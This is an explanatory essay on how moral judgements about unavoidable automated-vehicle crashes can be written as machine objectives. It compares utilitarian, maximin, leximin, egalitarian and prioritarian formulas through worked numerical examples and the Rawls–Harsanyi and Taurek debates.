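# Encoding moral judgements about unavoidable accidents as machine objectives

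## What it means to give a machine a moral objective for an unavoidable accident

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for all or part of a journey. The software continually compares the paths the vehicle could take next and selects one. Almost always, at least one path is safe. In an unavoidable accident, every available manoeuvre carries a substantial chance of harming someone. The software still selects one, and its choice determines who is put at risk.

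Since about 2014, engineers, philosophers and psychologists have argued over what that selection should aim at. The dispute is partly moral and partly about precision. People can judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, but a machine needs an objective, something definite that engineers build or train it to satisfy. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that testing vehicle software that learns from experience would require a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, and that nobody has found one yet.

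### Why crashes remain, and what decides where the harm falls

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made the engineering case for taking the problem seriously in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He argued that automated vehicles will crash even when every part works perfectly, that some of those crashes will call for complex ethical decisions, and that engineers have no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

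The claim that some crashes are unavoidable rests on physics and on other people's behaviour. According to Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight, so truly safe travel would require correct predictions of everyone nearby for that long. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation from which every possible path ends in a collision. Those who applied the idea to public roads conceded that even perfect sensors cannot guarantee safety while people and animals move unpredictably; a vehicle can only make such states less likely. Extreme caution would not solve the problem, because some drivers approach a stopped queue at speed and swing into a turning lane at the last moment. Sensors cannot distinguish this manoeuvre from the start of a rear-end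 crash, and a vehicle that took evasive action every time would itself be a hazard. Goodall's plainest example is an automated car waiting at a red light, with queued cars on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

Taking human drivers off the road would not eliminate collisions either. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists in the United States in 2000. This part of the argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that collisions will remain. Determining how many of them leave a vehicle with a morally difficult choice would require accident records.

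For the claim about ethical decisions, Goodall offers a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus drifts into the automated vehicle's lane. The vehicle can veer off the bridge, a certain and severe crash that involves no one else. It can meet the bus head-on, a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course and otherwise ends in a severe collision. Goodall suggests that the software score each path $X$ with a formula of this kind:

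$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the possible outcomes of the path, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of each outcome, and $s(x)$ is its severity. The software chooses the path with the lowest score.

The programmer makes a moral judgement in choosing whose injuries to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the severity for the people in the car is 10 for going off the bridge, 6 for hitting the bus head-on and 9 for a failed squeeze, and that the squeeze fails nine times in ten. Multiplying severity by probability gives scores of 10, 6 and 8.1, so the vehicle chooses the lowest and hits the bus head-on. If the programmer also counts the bus passengers by adding 5 to the severity of each collision with the bus, the scores become 10, 11 and 12.6, and the vehicle drives off the bridge, although the probabilities haven't changed.

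How a vehicle behaves in a crash has ethical consequences even if its makers program no ethics into it. Hübner and White (2018) observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the vehicle will react in some way. If its makers wrote no crash rule, its general driving controls determine the reaction. Software that can only brake in a straight line, for example, places the harm on whoever is in the lane and spares whoever stands beside it.

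Moral choices also arise in ordinary driving, long before any emergency. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving away from the truck makes a crash less severe on average, but over millions of miles it also shifts some crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who never consented. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats how a car brakes, follows other vehicles and passes cyclists as moral choices of the same sort, and rates them as more serious than the occasional dilemma.

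### The trolley problem

Discussions of unavoidable accidents usually start from a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, onto another, where there is one. Anyone on the track he enters will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and added a case in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge. Most people accept turning the tram and reject the push, though each kills one person to save five, and philosophers vary the details to find out why.

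A vehicle's case differs from the bystander's in two ways. First, its outcomes are uncertain. In Goodall's illustration, the software must decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. Second, the bystander makes a single decision about the people in front of her, while a vehicle's makers set the rule for a whole fleet months or years before any crash. Buyers, regulators and the public all have a stake in that rule, and across a fleet even a slight shift in risk causes a real number of extra crashes for some people.

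Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, regards uncertainty as a key difference between real accidents and trolley cases but still finds the comparison instructive. He reports a defence by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who treats trolley cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, that clarify priorities and need not resemble traffic. That is a good reason to use them in the search for principles, but the answers do not by themselves give a machine an objective, because a judgement about deaths that are certain does not settle how much weight to give a 10% chance of death. This gap matters for surveys such as the Moral Machine, which collected some 40 million answers to choices of this kind.

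### The forms an objective can take

An engineer can write the same moral concern in several forms, and the form determines what the machine is able to trade against what.

| Form | Definition | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function | A formula that gives each possible action a number, the lower the better | Multiply the chance of each collision by a severity score, add the results, and take the path with the smallest sum |
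| Reward | The number a learning system receives for an action, which training makes as large as possible | In a simulator, subtract 100 points whenever the vehicle hits a pedestrian |
| Constraint | A limit that an action must respect whatever it would gain elsewhere | Never mount the pavement |
| Lexicographic order | A ranking in which a lower priority counts only when all higher priorities tie | Avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second, objects third |
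| Preference model | A formula, fitted to people's choices, that predicts which of two outcomes they would choose | Predict whether people would rather the car hit a wall or a cyclist |

A cost function trades every outcome against every other. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which a car stuck behind a truck could change lanes for a better view of the traffic light. Each risk carries a penalty equal to its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing information from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. Both penalties equal 1, so the two risks count equally in the decision. Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrative.

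A lexicographic order rules out such exchanges but has odd results of its own. In 2015, the engineers Gerdes and Thornton proposed the order shown in the table. Goodall notes that a car following it might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when it could have braked and accepted a gentle collision. The ranking does not take the speed of impact into account.

Engineers can give a vehicle an objective by programming it or by training it. In programming, they write out a rule, which the software applies as written and an investigator can read after a crash. In training, they supply a reward or examples of good choices, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, so nobody writes the resulting rule. Goodall compares the choice to machine translation, where programs that learned from text overtook programs built on experts' rules. Goodall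 thinks learning is useful wherever people cannot articulate the rules they follow.

He acknowledges that a system that learns from drivers may copy what they do rather than what they think is right. Drivers might, for instance, shove a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save themselves. He also acknowledges that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network (a program made of many learned numerical weights), where only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

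The reward can come from a programmer or from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the system's behaviour, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains on that model's scores. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes this method for vehicles, arguing that a fixed, hand-written reward is brittle and philosophically contentious. But RLHF is contentious too, because someone still has to choose the people, the scenes they compare and the way to settle their disagreements.

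### Moral theories that could fill the objective

Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's welfare. Their rule for a vehicle is to take the action with the smallest total expected harm. A person's expected harm, or risk, is the probability that the vehicle hits them multiplied by the severity of the resulting injury. Under a maximin rule, the vehicle takes the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Egalitarians want burdens spread evenly. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) express this as a cost function that adds up the differences in risk between each pair of people, and the vehicle takes the path with the smallest sum.

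Suppose two people are in danger and the vehicle has three paths. Path A gives them expected harms of 0.1 and 0.5, path B 0.3 and 0.4, and path C 0.45 each. The utilitarian rule selects A, which has the lowest total, 0.6. The maximin rule selects B, where the worst-off person faces 0.4. The egalitarian rule selects C, where the expected harms are equal, although their total is the highest.

Deontologists hold that morality forbids or requires certain kinds of action and does not depend only on outcomes. Immanuel Kant's version prohibits treating a person merely as a means, which for a vehicle might become a rule against steering into a bystander to shield others. Contractualists look for principles that people would agree to, or that nobody could reasonably reject. For crashes, they would ask which rule road users would accept before knowing whether they would be the passenger, the cyclist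 or the pedestrian. Virtue ethics centres on character, and its traditional cardinal virtues are prudence, courage, temperance and justice. A designer who followed it would train a vehicle on good conduct suited to its role, which may differ between an ambulance and a family car.

### Four tests of precision

A vehicle's objective, whatever theory it is based on, has to cover every case, be computable from what the vehicle can sense, be consistent, and be justifiable to the people it affects. Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar list, which includes technical feasibility, general applicability and social acceptance.

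Short rules leave some cases undecided. Goodall recommends starting with a rule that vehicles prefer property damage to injury and injury to death. That rule doesn't settle the choice between two paths that lead to similar injuries, so he adds a separate safety metric for ties and a default of braking and evading for any remaining cases. Gaps in the rules are dangerous because a car whose program recommends no action may come to a complete stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road.

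A machine cannot reliably follow an instruction to spare the younger person. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. They have even less information about people inside other vehicles. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the software has no data on how many people are inside, where they sit or what seat belts and airbags protect them. It has the type of road user, a rough mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. An instruction to obey the law is also hard to encode, because words such as "obstruction" and "safe" have no definition that a computer could apply.

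Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, adapted to cars, is an example of an inconsistent rule. Under this law, a vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Braking hard before a collision injures the occupants by giving them whiplash, and failing to brake allows the collision, so the law prohibits both if taken literally, as a computer would take it.

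A moral objective can be complete, computable and consistent and still be hard to justify. An instruction to minimise the severity of injuries, for example, can direct a car at a motorcyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who does not, because the helmeted rider will probably suffer less. Riders who bought helmets could fairly complain that wearing them had made them more likely to be hit.

The most obvious instruction, "minimise harm", cannot cover every case or be computed until someone defines harm and finds a way to measure it. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) considers a car with two occupants that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. If only deaths count, and either crash would kill both people involved, the instruction does not determine which to hit. Grading injuries by severity would usually settle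 the choice, but someone has to assign the grades. Geisslinger and colleagues see no way to weigh a lifelong disability against a death, and they refuse to put lives and property on one monetary scale. The US Department of Transportation does assign a monetary value to preventing a death, $9.4 million in 2015, but Goodall warns against applying it where death is fairly certain, because it is meant for ranking safety improvements.

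The vehicle must also be able to calculate whatever scale of harm its makers adopt. Geisslinger and colleagues base theirs on kinetic energy, which rises with the severity of injuries. Software can estimate it from mass, speed and angle for every path in time to act on the result. However, the vehicle then minimises a physical quantity that usually goes with injury, rather than injury itself, and treats a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who receive the same energy as equally harmed.

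## Philosophical argument: rules that rank outcomes by harm

Once a vehicle's software has estimated the expected harm to each person from each possible path, it needs a rule for choosing a path. Several long-standing moral positions on how to weigh one person's loss against another's can be written as short formulas. These formulas often agree, and the cases where they disagree show what each position commits a designer to.

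### Three formulas and one accident

Let $h_i(u)$ stand for the expected harm to person $i$ if the vehicle performs manoeuvre $u$. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of these harms, $U$, the maximin rule the largest of them, $M$, and the egalitarian rule their spread, $S$:

$$U(u)=\sum_i h_i(u) \qquad M(u)=\max_i h_i(u) \qquad S(u)=\sum_{i<j}\left|h_i(u)-h_j(u)\right|$$

(The name "maximin" comes from maximising the minimum level of welfare. With harms in place of welfare, this becomes minimising the maximum.)

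In an invented example, a pedestrian has stepped in front of a car with one passenger, a cyclist is riding on the left, and a concrete barrier runs along the right. A harm of 1 means certain death.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Sum | Largest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B: swerve left | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
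| C: swerve into the barrier | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A utilitarian vehicle takes C and endangers its own passenger, because C has the smallest sum, 0.35. A maximin vehicle takes B and endangers the cyclist, because nobody faces more than 0.30 under B. B also has the smallest spread. A vehicle that puts its passenger first takes A and brakes towards the pedestrian. Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, came close to endorsing a passenger-first rule in 2016, when he said that a car sure of saving only one person should save the one inside. The philosopher Derek Leben quotes the remark in *Ethics for Robots* (2019). Every manoeuvre in the table is therefore right under some rule, although all the rules use the same estimates.

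These formulas do well on two of the four tests of precision, coverage and consistency. Each one assigns a number to every manoeuvre, so it settles every case except exact ties, and it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It is harder to establish whether a vehicle can obtain the harm figures and whether anyone can justify the result to the cyclist.

A designer who sees merit in two of the rules can combine them, for instance by minimising $U + wM$, where $w$ is a weight. B's total harm is 0.02 higher than C's, but its largest individual harm is 0.05 lower, so B scores better when $0.05w > 0.02$, or $w > 0.4$. With a weight of 0.3 the car hits the barrier, and with 0.5 it swerves towards the cyclist. The right value of $w$ cannot be measured or derived mathematically. Somebody has to decide how much extra total harm is worth accepting to reduce the largest individual harm, and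 that decision is as much a moral one as the choice between the pure rules.

The same weight can also have different effects in different formulas. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the sum by the number of road users, so that the balance between principles does not shift as that number grows. Dividing by three leaves the utilitarian choice unchanged, but it lowers the switching point in the example from 0.4 to about 0.13. A regulator who prescribed only the weight, and not the rest of the formula, would therefore do little to constrain the planner's choices.

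### Why spread fails as an objective

The egalitarian formula can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone, which the example does not show. If a fourth manoeuvre exposed all three people to a harm of 0.45, its spread would be zero, so a vehicle that minimised spread would choose it, even though the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger would all be better off under any of the three original manoeuvres. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

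It has already turned up in software. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, tried to soften the egalitarian rule by bringing in total harm. Their version multiplies each road user's expected harm by its squared distance from the average and adds up the products:

$$\sum_i \left(h_i-\bar h\right)^2 h_i$$

In one simulated emergency, a car was near two pedestrians and an oncoming vehicle. The table gives the expected harms for two of the car's options, measured by how much each road user's speed would change.

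| Option | Automated car | First pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle | Second pedestrian | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer hard, hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Steer hard, accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

Accelerating is worse for all four people, and it endangers a pedestrian whom the other option would spare. It still has the lower score because the second pedestrian's harm makes the first pedestrian's less exceptional, so the simulated car accelerated. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had worse consequences than their other two and suggest replacing the variance with another measure. This is a single scenario, but the problem can arise in others because the formula gives a score of zero whenever harms are equal, however large they are. A designer who cares about equality can use spread to choose between otherwise similar manoeuvres,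 but should not rely on it alone.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Maximin avoids this objection, since raising everyone's harm also raises the largest harm. John Rawls made a famous argument for it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would agree to in an "original position", where a "veil of ignorance" hides from each of them their wealth, talents and place in society. He argued that they would judge social arrangements by how the worst-off people fare, because any of them might turn out to be among the worst off.

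Leben applied this reasoning to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He asked what a self-interested person would accept without knowing whether they would be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the people involved, the available manoeuvres, and each person's probability of surviving each manoeuvre.
2. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest of these probabilities.
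3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If manoeuvres tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If no values remain, choose at random.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's article, works through a case with assumed figures. Four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits them, and each has a 0.05 chance of survival while the passenger has 0.99. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance and each pedestrian has 0.99. The algorithm chooses the manoeuvre with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car brakes. Braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03, so a difference of four percentage points in the minimum chance of survival outweighs nearly three expected deaths. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were exchanged, the car would swerve.

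Leben has two replies. He suggests that people who did not know which of the five they would be might accept the rule, and that any moral rule a machine follows without exception will sometimes give results that seem wrong. The first reply depends on what the people behind the veil know, which Harsanyi disputed. The second is true but gives no reason to prefer maximin, because it applies equally to every rule.

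Critics also worry that maximin rewards vulnerability. The passenger in this case is spared because hitting the wall would be so dangerous to him, and if the car had better airbags, it would have hit the wall. Leben answers that such dilemmas are rare and that safety equipment protects people in every ordinary crash, so nobody has a practical reason to go without it. That resolves the concern about incentives. On fairness, he denies that the vehicle "targets" anyone, because its program is designed to make the worst outcome as good as possible, not to harm a particular person. That distinction may not satisfy a cyclist who is hit because she wore a helmet, particularly since the designers could foresee this effect when they wrote the rule.

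When two actions tied on their lowest value, the 2017 algorithm set aside every value equal to that minimum, a procedure Leben called Maximin+. In his book he gives a counterexample in units of welfare. One action leaves three people with (1, 2, 2), and another leaves them with (1, 1, 2). The first is better for the second person and worse for nobody. But once Maximin+ has removed all the ones, only twos remain on both sides, so it cannot rank one action above the other. Leben therefore switched to leximin, which removes one tied value from each side at a time. After removing a single 1 from each side, leximin compares 2 with 1 and chooses the first action. He also proves that leximin never selects an action when another available action would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

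The change alters the answer to the classic trolley case, in which a tram will kill either one person on one track or five on the other. If the harm to each person is equal, Maximin+ removes all the deaths from the comparison and chooses at random. Leximin removes only one death from each side, which leaves four on the second track, so it steers the tram towards the one person.

A designer who decides to follow Rawls still has to choose a formula. De Moura and colleagues call one of their rules contractarian after Rawls, but it starts from the manoeuvre with the most equal harms and reduces the largest harm only if nobody else's harm rises. In an invented example, the most equal manoeuvre gives two people harms of 0.35 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.30. The second manoeuvre has both a lower maximum and a lower sum, so a maximin rule and a utilitarian rule would both select it.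 The contractarian rule excludes it because the second person's harm rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

### Harsanyi's different conclusion

The economist John Harsanyi also derived morality from a choice made in ignorance of one's own position, and he reached a form of utilitarianism. He assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person affected. With $n$ people, the expected harm to the chooser is then

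$$\frac{1}{n}h_1+\frac{1}{n}h_2+\dots+\frac{1}{n}h_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$$

which is the average harm. A rational, self-interested chooser minimises it. In the three-manoeuvre example the averages are about 0.137 for A, 0.123 for B and 0.117 for C, so the chooser takes C, as a utilitarian would. For a fixed group of people, the average and the sum always rank manoeuvres in the same order.

Harsanyi thought it irrational to base decisions only on the worst case. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he described a person who has a dull job in New York and an offer of a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. The flight carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash, so someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would stay in New York, and for the same reason would never get into a car.

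Leben accepts that a self-interested chooser should maximise expected value, but he defends maximin by limiting what the chooser knows. In his example, one arrangement gives 120 units of some good to one person and nothing to five others, and another gives all six people 10 units each. Someone with an equal chance of being each person expects 20 units from the first and 10 from the second, and would gamble on the first. But a chooser behind what Rawls's readers call a "thick" veil does not know how many people occupy each position. There could be five people with nothing or five million. The chooser therefore cannot form probabilities, and Leben thinks it prudent to protect whoever is in the worst position.

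The choice of formula therefore depends on what the parties know and how they treat risk. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) identifies the same contested assumptions in the Rawls–Harsanyi debate: the parties' attitude to risk, and whether they should treat positions as equally likely when they have no information about them. An algorithm will reflect whichever assumptions its designer adopts.

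The thick veil is hard to defend for road accidents. Rawls hid the size of social groups because he was choosing institutions that shape whole lives and did not want majorities to outvote minorities in advance. The designer of a crash rule has accident statistics and can count the people in front of the car, at least roughly. Leben also describes the veil inconsistently. He says that it should give a person an equal probability of being anyone, but also that the person should have no idea what their chances are. If the probabilities are equal, Harsanyi's arithmetic applies as soon as someone counts the people.

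Leben has another argument that does not depend on the veil. He regards morality as a solution to problems of cooperation among self-interested individuals, and argues that maximin, in its leximin form, produces cooperation in games where maximising the sum does not. This argument concerns repeated dealings in which people can choose to take part or defect. A pedestrian about to be hit has no such choice, although road users may well be less willing to accept automated vehicles if the rule regularly sacrifices a few for many.

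### Keeling's objections and a test with a hundred people

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, accepts that vehicles may have to distribute unavoidable risks but rejects Leben's rule for doing so. In one objection, he notes that the people in Rawls's original position distribute "primary goods", things that anyone would want whatever their plans, such as liberties and income. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a *probability* of survival is one. On his view, the people in Leben's version are choosing among gambles over a good, so Rawls's argument doesn't transfer without further support.

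Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property, an axiom of standard rational choice theory. Under this axiom, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps very small, at which they would still prefer a gamble with a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of A and an $\varepsilon$ chance of C to receiving B for certain. Anyone who ranks gambles by their worst outcome violates the axiom, because the gamble then ranks no higher than C however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The flight to Chicago is an informal example of the same problem. Leben can answer that his rule compares people's survival chances, not the worst outcomes of gambles, but he derives the rule from a self-interested choice made under uncertainty, and the axiom governs such choices.

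An invented case shows a moral drawback of maximin. A vehicle can take a path that exposes one person to an expected harm of 0.31, or a path that exposes a hundred people to 0.30 each. Under maximin, the vehicle takes the second path because the largest individual harm is 0.01 lower. This spares the one person but raises the total expected harm from 0.31 to 30, equivalent to about thirty deaths.

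Leximin does not help, because it compares other people's harms only when the worst harms are exactly equal, and here they are 0.31 and 0.30. If the one person's risk were 0.30, the worst harms would tie, and leximin would choose the path with one person because the other path puts ninety-nine more people at the same risk. A change of a hundredth therefore reverses the decision, and since no vehicle can estimate injury risk that precisely, sensor noise could decide the outcome. Rounding all harms to the nearest 0.05 would create a tie here and give the better answer, but the same kind of reversal would then occur at the boundary between two rounded values.

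A family of rules between the sum and the maximum gives extra weight to larger harms without giving them absolute priority. Philosophers call the general view prioritarianism. A simple version squares each person's expected harm before adding. In the three-manoeuvre example, the squared scores are about 0.160 for A, 0.093 for B and 0.123 for C, so the vehicle chooses B, as it does under maximin. In the hundred-person case, the scores are about 0.096 for the path with one person and 9 for the path with a hundred, so the vehicle spares the hundred. Any power above roughly 1.1 gives B in the first case, and any power below about 140 spares the hundred in the second. Somebody has to set the power, which is another moral weight, but a wide range of settings avoids the worst result of each pure rule.

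Applying maximin case by case has a further problem when a fleet meets the same kinds of accident repeatedly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two situations recur equally often. In one, the car must impose a harm of 0.30 on a pedestrian or 0.31 on its passenger. In the other, it must impose 0.30 on a pedestrian or 0.31 on a cyclist. Maximin puts the harm on the pedestrian both times, so across the two situations pedestrians bear 0.60 and everyone else bears nothing. Choosing the other option each time would leave passengers and cyclists with 0.31 each and pedestrians with none. Protecting the worst-off person in every accident can therefore leave the worst-off group with much more harm than necessary. Minimising total harm in each accident, by contrast, also minimises the total across all accidents, provided that one choice does not affect the next situation.

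### Whether the numbers should count

These comparisons support the sum, but it rests on an assumption that some philosophers reject. The American philosopher John Taurek attacked that assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance.

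His main reason is that no single person suffers the combined loss. Each of the five stands to lose one life, as does the one. He thinks five deaths do not add up to a larger loss for anybody, just as many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He would save five valuable objects from a burning building rather than one because five are worth more, but he thinks people matter because of what each of them stands to lose.

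In his second argument, Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to the one person, whom he calls David. Surely David may use it to save his own life. But Taurek asks why, if five deaths were so much worse than one that a stranger had to prevent them, David would not have to prevent them too.

Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that people may give their own lives special weight, so we cannot infer what an impartial stranger should do from David's permission to save himself. Defenders of passenger-first cars who claim to act for a driver in David's position would have to show that this permission passes to a manufacturer programming thousands of cars for other people. Parfit also rejected the inference that total suffering does not matter because nobody experiences all of it. If fifty people are in pain, there is more pain than if one is.

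Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why numbers matter without adding up harms across people. Suppose a rescuer who can save either of two strangers tosses a coin to decide, and then a third stranger appears beside the second. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the third person can complain that their life counted for nothing, so the rescuer should save the two. Leben uses a similar argument from Scanlon to support leximin, which also cancels equal harms against each other and decides by what remains. The argument works only when the harms are equal, so it does not settle a vehicle's choice between one person at 0.31 and a hundred at 0.30, where the common-sense view that numbers matter is strongest.

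Others would hold a lottery weighted by group size, giving the five a five-in-six chance of being saved and the one a one-in-six chance. A vehicle could easily run such a lottery, but if it saved the one, its makers would have to explain to five families that their relatives had died because of a random draw.

For vehicles, the best reply to Taurek is to judge the rule before anyone knows who will be in danger. Suppose six people know that one of them will be alone and five together, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. Each person's chance of survival is 50% under a coin toss, about 72% under the weighted lottery, and 83% if the rescuer always saves the larger group, so all six have a selfish reason to choose the last policy. Taurek himself allowed that a public rescue service might follow such a policy if everyone at risk would have agreed to it beforehand, and crash rules for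 a fleet are much closer to public policy than to one man's decision about who gets his drug.

However, the agreement depends on everyone having equal chances. Someone who walks to work and never drives knows that they will almost always be the pedestrian. If pedestrians are usually alone and cars usually carry several people, a rule that saves the larger number will protect that person less often than it protects people in cars. A utilitarian formula is easiest to defend where its risks and benefits fall on roughly the same people, and a designer could use accident data to check whether they do.

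### What a formula still leaves open

Someone must decide whose harms to count before a formula over expected harms can be applied. Suppose the car in the three-manoeuvre example carries a second passenger who faces the same risks as the first. The sums become 0.42, 0.39 and 0.70, and the utilitarian choice moves from C to B. The maxima do not change, so maximin needs less information about how many people are in a car, which is an advantage when the sensors cannot see inside it. Leben would give each occupant a separate value and assume an average number where the count is unknown. De Moura and colleagues treat a vehicle as one road user however many people it carries, so a full minibus and a lone driver count equally in their sums.

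Designers may also want to count harm to some people more heavily. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that a car does not deliberate about morality, and that the task is to build what they call a minimally harming machine. Human experts would decide during design which facts carry moral weight, such as whether someone is a child or the car's own passenger. One policy they mention would always put a child pedestrian's safety ahead of the passenger's. Multiplying the harm to the child by a large number would produce that result in most cases, but the reasons for choosing that number come from claims and duties, which neither the sum nor the maximum of harms represents.

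Leben would let a vehicle use age and body size where they affect a person's chance of surviving, but not religion, race or occupation. He would count harm to animals only where no human is at risk of harm. These limits are defensible, but setting them requires substantial moral judgement before the software compares any numbers.

The formulas also need a single scale for injuries and death. Leben uses the probability of survival as a stand-in for health, because large databases link the speed and angle of impact to fatalities. On that scale, a crash that is certain to paralyse someone and certain not to kill them counts as no loss, though he says he is willing to revise the scale. He also considers multiplying a person's chance of survival by the healthy years they have left. A person with a 0.5 chance and 30 such years scores 15, and a person with a 0.8 chance and 5 years scores 4, so the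 second person becomes the worse off despite having the higher chance of survival. He regards this as compatible with the original position but concedes that it comes close to weighing people by their social value.

In the simulation by de Moura and colleagues, the scale used to measure harm may have mattered more than the moral theory. They meant to multiply each road user's change of speed by a factor for physical vulnerability, but they set the factor to 1 for everyone because the speeds were too low for their fatality curves to distinguish the road users. A change of 4 m/s therefore counted the same for a pedestrian as for a person inside a car. All three of their rules led to a collision with a pedestrian, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule, 4 m/s under the contractarian and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian. That agreement surely came in part from the scale, which ignored the protection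 that a car body gives, and not only from the moral theories.

Maximin is somewhat less sensitive to the harm scale than the utilitarian rule. Rescaling the final harm figures without changing their order does not affect the maximin choice, because the largest harm remains the largest. It can change the utilitarian choice, as happened when the harms were squared in the three-manoeuvre example. Maximin's advantage shrinks when harms are weighted by probability, because multiplying a probability by a severity requires meaningful distances between grades of injury, whichever rule the vehicle follows.

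Designers also have to choose between probable and worst-case harm. Leben applies maximin to each person's chance of survival. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* also cites Rawls, but applies maximin to the greatest harm that could occur, whatever its probability. It does so because a high chance of a light injury and a low chance of a fatal one can have the same expected harm, and a planner may want to treat them differently.

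The two versions can select different manoeuvres in the same accident. Suppose the pedestrian's 0.40 under manoeuvre A is a 50% chance of an injury with a severity of 0.8, the cyclist's 0.30 under B is a 30% chance of death, with a severity of 1, and the passenger's 0.35 under C is a 70% chance of an injury with a severity of 0.5. Maximin selects B if it compares expected harm, but C if it compares the worst possible harm, because nobody can suffer more than 0.5 under C.

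A rule that ignores probability is difficult to apply on a real road. Almost every path carries a remote chance of killing someone, so almost every manoeuvre would have the same worst case, a death, and the rule could not rank them. The designer would have to add a threshold below which the software disregards a risk. If the threshold were one in a hundred, the software would disregard the risks to a hundred people who each faced a chance of death just under that level, although on average almost one of them would die.

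## Philosophical argument: duties, claims and disagreement between theories

To minimise total harm, a vehicle needs an estimate of the expected harm to each person under each manoeuvre. Many people also believe in duties that these estimates leave out. They think it matters whether a car hits someone who was already in its path or steers into someone who was safe, even when the expected harm is the same. Software can take account of that difference only if its designers also give it information about the car's course, the history of the emergency and the purpose of each manoeuvre.

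### What a ban on redirecting harm requires

Suppose a designer forbids the vehicle to raise anyone's expected harm above the level they would face if it kept to a default course. If $u_0$ is the default, the vehicle may perform manoeuvre $u$ only when

$$h_i(u)\le h_i(u_0)\quad\text{for every person } i$$

Someone has to define the default, and a neutral definition is hard to find. In the earlier three-manoeuvre example, the car chooses A under the ban if the default is to brake in the lane, but B if it had already begun to move left and the default is to complete that move. The harm estimates are the same in both cases, so the definition of the default settles the moral question. Braking in the lane seems natural on a straight, empty road, but it endangers the car's own passengers when a truck is close behind, and a car halfway through a lane change has no single lane to brake in.

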